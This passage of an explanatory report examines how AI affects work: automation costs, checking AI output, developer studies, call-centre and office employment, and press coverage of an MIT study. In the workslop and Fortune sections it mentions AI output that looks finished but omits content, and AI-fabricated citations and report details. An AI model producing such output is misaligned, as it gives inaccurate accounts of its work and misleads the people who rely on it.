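Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept problem-solving, which takes more training. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept counting and stocking. The same pattern held across the other occupations. Autor and Thompson also found that the number of tasks had a separate effect, as occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink.

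They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that firms needed fewer of them. That would matter for AI too, because wages could rise for the remaining clerks while many others lose their jobs.

The MIT acceptance rates count expert and inexpert tasks alike, so AI could raise the expertise needed in one occupation and lower it in another, even if both have the same 60% acceptance rate. If AI writes routine drafts and people deal with the failures, the remaining work probably needs more expertise. For example, a lawyer who checks contracts has to recognise a missing clause. But if AI does the difficult analysis and a person only compares the output with a list, the firm could hire someone with less training.

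### What it costs to put AI to work

Mertens and colleagues give several reasons why the success rates overstate what firms could automate now. Their sample probably overrepresents occupations that are easy to survey, and the others may be harder to automate. A firm would also have to connect the AI to its records, which can be expensive, and regulation may prevent it.

They also mention "last-mile" costs, the expense of fitting a general AI system to one firm's data, software and procedures. These costs are mostly fixed, so they are harder for small firms to recover. If the setup cost $50,000, a firm saving $53 on each checked task would need about 950 tasks to recover it. A firm with 100 such tasks a week would do that in less than ten weeks, while a firm with two a week would take about nine years.

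In their November 2026 commentary, Thompson and Saccocio treat cost as the main question. They argue that firms will hand over work when AI is cheaper than a person, including the cost of reviewing and correcting its output for each task. They cite their group's earlier study of computer vision (AI that interprets images), which found that tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages paid for vision work were worth automating at the costs of the time. A factory that bakes more than 70 million loaves a year might install cameras to check for spoiled ingredients, but a corner bakery would never earn back the expense.

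Language models have a much lower entry cost because a firm can pay per use for a model someone else built. Thompson and Saccocio accept this, but expect the step from "usually right" to "reliably right" to remain expensive. They see AI as a collaborator for most tasks.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which Thompson co-authored, models a firm's choice of how accurate to make its AI system. More accuracy saves more labour, but each further gain needs more data and computing than the last, so costs rise steeply near perfection. It is often cheapest to stop earlier and have people handle what the system can't. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation can be permanent, even where full automation is technically possible.

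The model covered 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations. For firms that build their own systems, it was worth automating work that accounted for about 11% of the pay for those tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share was much larger when one provider could spread the cost of a system across the whole economy.

Language models are closer to that second case, so the 11% is a poor guide to text work. The developer has already paid to train the model and sells it to millions of customers. If the next version is more accurate, the developer bears the steep cost of that accuracy, and each firm gets the improvement for little or nothing. Firms still have to pay for setup and checking, so those costs are the stronger part of Thompson and Saccocio's argument.

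### When the minimum is enough

These objections may well underestimate substitution. A lot of routine work, like the restaurant check, gains nothing from quality above the minimum. Firms don't check every human draft, so it would be odd to require a full review of all AI work.

Higher acceptance rates also make checking less worthwhile. The table changes only the acceptance rate from the earlier example, which had 165 minutes of work by hand, a 20-minute check and labour at $40 an hour.

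| Acceptance rate | Average time per task with checking | Cost of a bad answer above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86 minutes | $143 |
| 80% | 53 minutes | $177 |
| 95% | 28 minutes | $377 |
| 99% | 22 minutes | $1,443 |

Raising the share of acceptable answers from 60% to 80% saves a lot of working time but hardly changes which tasks a firm should leave unchecked. That decision changes much more near 100%. At 99%, the worker spends 20 of the 22 minutes checking answers that are almost always acceptable, and the firm checks 100 answers for each failure it prevents. On the survey's trend, AI is still years away from reaching 99% on a task of this length.

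A firm could reduce checking on some tasks while the model's overall acceptance rate is still far below 99%. It could check everything at first, find the kinds of work where the model almost never fails, and then check only one answer in ten to notice if that changes. For those tasks, checking time would fall from 20 minutes per answer to an average of two. Firms would probably do this first for simple work where mistakes cost little. Contracts and medical records would need full checking for much longer, because one missed error can cost more than thousands of checks.

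## What workplaces show about substitution and assistance

Programming is one of the easiest places to see what people do with AI output at work, because software companies record who wrote each change to their code, who checked it and whether someone later undid it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026.

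In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

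### Twice the code, less human review

The company's total pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, and AI took over much of the checking.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
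| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But a defect can go unnoticed for months, and this measure leaves out service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The result is good evidence that most of the AI-written code was usable, but weaker evidence that it was as good as earlier code.

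AI probably did not cause the whole increase in output. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a rise of 46%, but some other methods gave much smaller effects. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The company paid for unlimited use, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

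If AI wrote 90% of the pull requests and people reviewed 68% of the total, then between 22% and 32% came from AI and went out without a colleague's review. These pull requests look most like substitution, although the developers who requested the changes may have read them. AI also replaced some of the work of reviewing code, as well as writing it.

The rest of the evidence fits assistance, and the company does not seem to have needed fewer developers. Total pull requests grew faster than pull requests per developer, which implies that roughly 50% more people were submitting code. Some of the additional people were probably managers who had written little code before.

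### How much people delegate

Other figures for AI use in programming are lower than 90%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of more than 30 million Python contributions by about 160,000 developers. By the end of 2024, AI was helping to write around a third of new functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States.

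*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at the public AI projects of 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. The true share is probably higher, since developers can use AI without leaving a trace. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific AI users accounted for it.

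These figures measure different things in different places, so they do not form a trend. They also do not distinguish between a developer handing AI a whole job, which is closer to substitution, and a developer planning the change and rewriting half of the result, which is assistance. The work can be labeled "AI-written" in both cases.

### From code to finished software

Writing more code does not produce a proportional increase in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

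The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

| Measure of output | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
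| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the difference to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at the next stage. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is of little use without the other.

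A simplified version of their model has one stage and gives both inputs equal weight:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $A$ is AI output, $H$ is human effort, $Y$ is the finished product, and all three start at 1. The exponent is (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If AI output rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, the finished product rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited AI output would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, but the finished product would have a ceiling with any weights.

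The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. Most had seen more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either the additional apps are not very good or people have not found them yet, and the data cannot show which.

These findings are consistent with AI assisting people and human work being the bottleneck. They also match the O-ring argument that good human work becomes more valuable when AI does the steps around it. But the study did not measure employment, and it leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. The developers also chose whether to adopt AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

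*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials of the oldest of the three tools, an autocomplete assistant, covering 4,867 developers at three companies. Developers who received the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

### Time spent managing AI

People spend part of the time AI saves on supervising it. LaMontagne's *AI and Productivity* reports that Thompson cites research by the economist Anders Humlum finding that people spend roughly half their time with LLMs managing them. This work includes checking quality, looking for bias and refining prompts. LaMontagne gives no sample or study design, so the figure is only a rough indication.

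It also does not show whether AI saves time, because that depends on how long the whole job would take without AI. Even a long check can be quicker than doing the task by hand.

METR made that comparison with experienced open-source developers and the AI tools of early 2025. The developers were 19% slower with AI, as He and colleagues recount, though LaMontagne reports that they believed they were 20% more productive. The tools have improved a great deal since, and later studies mostly find gains. The developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to be careful with surveys in which workers estimate how much time they save or lose by using AI.

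AI can also change which tasks people spend time on. Frank Nagle and other researchers observed more than 187,000 developers over two years, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Those with access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent more time coding and less on project management. This is also assistance, because the developers kept their jobs and did more of their main work.

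### Workslop

Checking is harder to see when someone other than the AI user does it. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) use "workslop" to mean AI output that looks finished but leaves the recipient to work out what is missing and fix it. It might be a report with tidy headings but no analysis, like the training plan in the MIT survey whose quiz section contained no quiz.

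The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. BetterUp reports that 40% had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took about two hours to resolve. It estimates the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 staff.

These two costs are consistent only if the $186 a month applies just to the 40% of employees who received workslop. If it applied to every employee, the company would lose about $22 million a year. Averaged over the whole staff, the cost is closer to $74 a month per employee.

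The survey relied on people's memory and on their guess that AI had produced the work. It gives no comparable figure for bad work by people, which also takes time to fix, and it does not count the time senders saved. If a sender saved two hours and 45 minutes, the median task length in the MIT survey, and the recipient lost two hours, the firm would still gain 45 minutes. BetterUp also sells services it presents as a remedy.

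Later work focuses more on why workslop happens than on how common it is. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) draw on three years of interviews and workshops with more than 50 companies. They warn that workers have an incentive to use AI to quickly produce work that looks impressive but contains errors. Their suggestions include planting occasional errors to test whether employees are checking, and rewarding those who are. Interviews cannot show how often this happens. In *AI Workslop*, a commentary for the Wharton business school, Walther (2026) treats workslop as the visible symptom of a larger problem.

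Workslop is a kind of failed substitution. The sender treats the AI's answer as finished, and the recipient does the part that the sender skipped. In the sender's records, AI would appear to have done the whole task.

### Call centres

Customer support is one of the text-heavy jobs where people most expected AI to replace workers. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by a workforce data company, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such declines since at least 2009. The reversal is clear but slow, at about 2% a year.

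The decline in call-centre employment started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other office work, but after ChatGPT's launch it stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing. A general office slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, though causes specific to call centres, such as customers moving to websites and apps, remain possible.

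Most people who leave for other work do not get better jobs. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

In the Philippines, by contrast, contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to the national industry association. The figures appear in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, who points out that firms may still have cut some positions while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without AI.

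Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine total covers one country, includes back-office work as well as calls, and stops at the end of 2025. Some work may also have moved there from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune in May 2026 that labour is easier to trade across borders when language is less of an obstacle. If so, AI that assists workers in one country could reduce jobs in another.

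### Missing office jobs

The wider employment data show a similar slowdown in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. According to the report, these jobs are missing because firms never hired the workers, not because they laid them off.

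The size of the gap depends on the old trend. The gap is 4.5% of the expected total, so annual white-collar growth only had to be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower than before to produce all of it. But the recent fall does not depend on any trend. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The report names AI as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The decline began in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release, which is probably too soon for AI to explain its start. AI's effect could well have grown since.

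Entry-level hiring gives a somewhat stronger hint of substitution. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The Straits Times also cites a Stanford study of payroll data that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, mostly because of weaker hiring. The Stanford researchers describe this as an early pattern, not proof of cause. In June, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment.

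Job openings have recently moved in the opposite direction. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that in October openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. These figures cover only one month, and openings may not lead to hires. The overall hiring rate did not change, and layoffs stayed near historic lows.

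Some large firms have mentioned AI when announcing layoffs. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists 21,000 job losses at Oracle, 8,000 at Meta and 4,000 planned at Cisco. But Oracle and Cisco were cutting jobs to shift resources to AI, which is different from having AI do the laid-off workers' jobs.

Both substitution and assistance can slow hiring. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour. A call centre with the same number of issues would need 13% fewer hours of work, even though a person still handled every customer. Employment totals alone would not show whether AI had assisted workers in this way or a chatbot had handled 13% of the customers by itself.

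### Why acceptance rates predict neither

The MIT acceptance rates would have been a poor guide to where people delegate work to AI. In the April data, raters accepted answers more often in construction than in computer work. Yet at some companies, programmers now have AI write most of the code. Builders do little of their work in writing, and the models have improved since the survey. Programmers can also run code, test it and undo a bad change, so a firm can tolerate more failures from AI.

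An AI system that produces good output does not necessarily assist people well. LaMontagne reports economist David Autor's example of CheXpert, an AI system that reads chest X-rays. On its own, it did as well as two-thirds of radiologists. When radiologists used it as an aid, their performance got worse because they tended to defer to it even when their own judgement was right. Rating only the system's answers would not have revealed this decline.

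Employment also depends on demand. Philippine firms might win enough contracts from abroad to keep workers busy even as those workers become more productive. But The Straits Times notes that proposed American limits on offshoring could prevent that, however good the AI's answers are.

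## How the press described the finding

Mertens and colleagues released the April version of their paper on 2 April 2026. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* and ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* appeared the same day. Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* and Startup Fortune's *MIT Research* followed on 3 April. Most of the figures in these articles can be traced to the paper, but the journalists often didn't say which models, task lengths or scores a figure covered.

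### Fortune's verdict

Fortune's headline ended with "most of the time AI is still just 'minimally sufficient'". In the study, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, meaning they scored 7 or higher, but only about one in ten scored exactly 7. It would have been accurate to write that AI's work is acceptable most of the time and better than an average worker's about a quarter of the time.

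The article repeats the mistake when it states that models "scored a 7 in roughly 65% of tasks" as of late 2025. The 65% is an estimate of how often frontier models score 7 or higher on tasks that take a person three to four hours. In the April version, the estimates for the newest frontier models range from about 79% on five-minute tasks to 60% on 24-hour tasks, so the article needed to give the task length with the 65% figure.

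Fortune also wrote that the chance of a superior score never exceeded 50%, however much time a model had. The times in the study are how long a person would need for each task, and the researchers did not vary the time models had. The 50% limit seems to come from a footnote about frontier models from the second quarter of 2024. It also holds for the average 2025 model, whose chance of a superior score is about 41% for a one-minute task and falls as tasks get longer.

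According to the article, this means AI is more likely to fail than succeed when a job requires several steps, creativity or precision. But a score of 9 means that an answer is better than an average worker's, not that the task was hard. An average worker's typical output would score an 8, so the worker would also fail this test. The survey's closest measure of the number of steps is task length, and acceptance rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer.

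Fortune's examples from outside the study were better grounds for caution. The consulting firm Deloitte produced reports for government clients in Australia and Canada that turned out to contain many fabrications. A law firm apologised after AI-generated fake citations appeared in a bankruptcy filing. In both cases the work had already left the firm, so presumably someone there had found it acceptable. A rater in the MIT survey might well have given such work a 7 or higher. These examples are a reason to doubt how well an acceptance rate measures accuracy, which is a different problem from AI only reaching the minimum.

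### The intern comparison

Fortune compared the models' performance to that of a "disenchanted intern", who meets minimum benchmarks but needs someone else to refine the work. The survey's rating scale refers to an average worker, never an intern, so the phrase doesn't reflect the questions raters answered.

The comparison to an intern is partly right, because a manager expects to read everything an intern writes, use some of it as it stands and fix the rest. That is a reasonable way to treat work that fails 40% of the time, especially when most of the failures need only editing.

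The word "disenchanted" is the worst part of the description. A disenchanted intern could do better but doesn't care enough to try, and a manager would respond with encouragement or a warning. The survey has no evidence that AI models behave this way. A firm would deal with a mistake like the calamari overcharge by checking the arithmetic or using a better model.

An intern is also one person with a fairly stable level of ability, while the survey's averages combine GPT-5 with much weaker models. A firm would choose one of the stronger models, so the averages don't reflect the performance it would get.

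The distribution of scores doesn't fit the comparison to an intern either. On scenarios meant for experienced workers, superior answers outnumbered barely sufficient ones by more than two to one. Most managers would be very pleased with those results from an intern, although much of the remaining work needed correcting.

In one respect, the comparison is unfair to the intern. An intern can ask what the customer wanted last time and learn from a manager's corrections. The models in the survey had one attempt each and could not ask questions or get feedback. An intern whose first drafts were no better than the models' might be far more useful by the end of the summer.

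### Axios and the missing evidence on jobs

Axios reported that the MIT research found AI will change how people work but is "not going to replace them en masse". Mertens and colleagues do not conclude this. They had no data on employment and warn that gradual improvement in AI does not mean workers "will be insulated from AI automation effects".

Axios may still be right about mass replacement, and its article includes some evidence from elsewhere. Companies gave AI as the reason for 10% of job cuts in February 2026, though some may have been using it as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway. But one month of data can't support a prediction, and attributing the prediction to MIT makes it sound much better established than it is.

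The Axios article is more careful about quality. It warns that "good enough" is not the same as reliable, which is fair because a score of 7 does not establish reliability. It then goes too far in explaining the differences between kinds of work. The 47% acceptance rate for legal work is in the April version, but Axios attributes it to the need for precision, judgement and strategic guidance, which is not a finding of the survey. Neither is its comment that AI is weak at the coordination and decision-making in managers' jobs. Both explanations are plausible, but the raters scored whole answers, and the published acceptance rates do not separate judgement from other skills.

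The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry policy blog, also treated a finding about what models can do as a finding about what is happening to workers. It cited the study as evidence that AI's "labor market impact" is unfolding broadly and consistently. The paper's "rising tide" refers to the models' rising success rates, to which firms could respond smoothly, suddenly or not at all.

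### ZDNET and accounts closer to the paper

ZDNET included the condition "at a minimally sufficient quality level" when it quoted the projection for 2029, and said the slower shift gives workers more time to adapt. The aggregator Briefly excerpted the article on its page *New MIT jobs report*, including ZDNET's summary that models completed 60% of tasks at a minimally sufficient level without human help and only 26% at superior quality.

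The 60% and 26% figures are the two most useful numbers in the early coverage because together they show that a good part of the acceptable work was well above the minimum. Readers need to know that the 26% is part of the 60%, or they might add the two and think that 86% of answers were usable. The summary also leaves out average quality, so readers can't tell from it how many answers only just passed.

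ZDNET called the study a "jobs report", an odd name, since Americans normally use it for the government's monthly employment figures. Startup Fortune adopted the name and told readers that "the panic selling of career plans can probably stop". The survey didn't count jobs, so it offers little support for career advice.

Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work* gave a short and mostly accurate account. It cited more than 17,000 worker evaluations and over 3,000 tasks, and reported that AI did roughly half to three-quarters of text-related tasks to a minimally sufficient standard. However, it attributed the results to "current" systems, although some of the models dated from 2023.

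### Smaller errors and how they spread

Several claims were close to the April version but changed its meaning. One appears in *AI angst mutates into ‘FOBO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a second article in the same magazine, published on 5 April.

| Source | Claim | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | By 2029 most AI models will manage 80–95% of text-based tasks | Frontier models could succeed 80–95% of the time on most of these tasks, if the trend continues |
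| Axios | AI could do about 50% of text-based tasks in 2024 and 65% by 2025 | These are frontier models' success rates on tasks of three to four hours |
| Axios | The study measures usable work in "real-world settings" | Models answered written scenarios that an LLM had made up |
| ZDNET | A human manager determined the quality | Workers predicted how a hypothetical manager would view each answer |
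| Lichtenberg | Success rates rise by 15–16 percentage points a year | About 7–9 points a year, calculated from the published regression |

Axios also described the 2029 projection as a share of tasks. This mistake matters most to employers, who could hand over 90% of tasks if AI always did them well, but would have to check every answer if AI failed at each task one time in ten.

The yearly gain is harder to check because the April text is loosely worded. It gives an improvement of 8 to 11 percentage points "over our observation period", which lasted 15 months. The regression behind it shows that this is the total for the period, with the success rate rising from about 71% to 79% for a five-minute task and from about 48% to 60% for a 24-hour task. Fortune's figure of up to 11 points "each year" is therefore slightly too high, and Lichtenberg's is roughly twice the correct one.

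The number of ratings is also easy to mistake for the number of workers. The 17,205 ratings in the April version came from about 3,400 people, who each scored five answers. Fortune reported that more than 11,000 tasks were tested, but that figure is the pool the researchers planned to cover eventually.

Some errors grew as other sites repeated the story. Fortune wrote in its headline that MIT had "created duplicate AI workers", but the researchers had only given 41 existing models the same instructions. HumanPages.ai wrote in a company blog post, *MIT Sent AI to Do Our Jobs. It Struggled*, that "MIT cloned AI workers" and that the researchers had built AI agents modelled on real occupations. The post describes the outcome as mostly confused AI, which is hard to reconcile with a 60% acceptance rate. Its wording suggests that the writer started from Fortune's headline, though the post could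 have another source.

The outlet Briefly quotes the sentence about 2029 from ZDNET's article but omits the words about minimally sufficient quality. A reader would reasonably assume that 80% to 95% was the forecast for good work.

The MIT researchers knew about at least some of the coverage. Their group's news page lists the Fortune story, with the headline about duplicate workers, and the articles from ZDNET and Startup Fortune.

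### Reassurance and alarm from the same data

On 3 April, Fortune told workers worried about being replaced that the research would probably reassure them. Two days later, Lichtenberg cited the research to argue that "FOBO", the fear of becoming obsolete, is rational and that "the MIT data confirms it". Both articles drew on the same 17,000 ratings.

Press accounts differed partly because they expressed progress in different ways. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, frontier models' success rate on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% to about 65%, which sounds like steady improvement with plenty left to do. Lichtenberg instead reported that the length of tasks models complete half the time rose from three or four hours to an entire week. This is consistent with the paper, because at a doubling time of 3.8 months, task length doubles about four times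 in 15 months, from three or four hours to between 46 and 62 hours.

The first description is better for most readers. Because the survey's curve is so flat, the change in task length exaggerates progress. A worker who reads that AI has gone from half-day tasks to week-long ones will probably imagine a much bigger change than a manager would have seen in the answers.

The articles also stressed different parts of the result. Lichtenberg asked whether AI could do these tasks well enough for a manager to accept the output without edits, and answered "already yes". Fortune focused on how rarely the output was superior. Both points have a basis in the study, but a high acceptance rate does not confirm that workers will become obsolete. Workers may still be at risk if their employers need only acceptable answers, even if AI rarely gives superior ones.

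Lichtenberg includes more of the qualifications, explaining that the projections assume continued progress at the recent pace, mentioning the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work, and quoting the paper's warning that "gradualism is not inherently protective". Lichtenberg also cites Goldman Sachs economists who put AI adoption at fewer than 19% of American establishments. The gap between what models can do in a survey and what firms use them for is a good reason not to read the acceptance rate as a measure of current job losses.

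The reassuring stories make two arguments, and the one about gradual progress is stronger. Fortune argued mostly that the AI's work was low quality, which the distribution of scores does not support. Axios and ZDNET argued that progress is gradual, which the study was designed to test. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy likewise called the rising tide "ultimately good news" because it gives governments, workers and firms time to adapt. How good the news is depends on how much time they have. The April projection of 80% to 95% was for 2029, less than three years after the stories came out.

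*Rising Tides*, an essay on Substack, objects to the metaphor because a tide lifts everything, while the study covers only text-heavy work that had already passed a filter for time savings, with digitally fluent raters and a minimally sufficient standard. The essay credits the researchers with being open about these limits. Its point about the filter is fair, and few of the news stories explained that physical work had dropped out before anyone rated an answer. Its point about the standard is weaker, because the researchers found nearly the same gentle slope when they counted only average or superior work.

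### Coverage after the July revision

Later accounts used the new data. In a 5 August article for MIT Sloan, the university's business school, Murray used the July figures throughout the main results: more than 60,000 evaluations, over 6,000 tasks and projected success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030. Murray replaced the 50% to 65% comparison that Axios had used with the July estimate for 90-minute tasks, which rose from 60% to over 70%. The article still gave the paper's April title, which included the word "preliminary".

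Murray also included Mertens's answer to the question raised by the April headlines. Mertens expects the models to be extremely capable on many tasks by the end of the decade, but does not expect entire occupations to disappear, because many jobs include tasks that language models cannot do. The article correctly presents this as an expert's forecast rather than a result of the survey.

The August article is less informative about quality than the two numbers ZDNET published in April. Murray explains that raters judged whether answers were minimally sufficient, average or better than average, but reports only that AI can do a minimally sufficient job on 50% to 75% of text-based tasks. Readers could easily conclude, as they could from Fortune, that the work was never better than minimally sufficient.

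In November, Thompson and Saccocio avoided the phrase "minimally sufficient" in a commentary for the magazine that had printed the intern comparison. They wrote that the best models' work was "usable as-is" in about two-thirds of cases. This is harder to misread, since "usable" does not suggest an upper limit on quality. But they gave no figure for average or superior work either, so the magazine's readers still could not tell that more of the answers were superior than barely sufficient.
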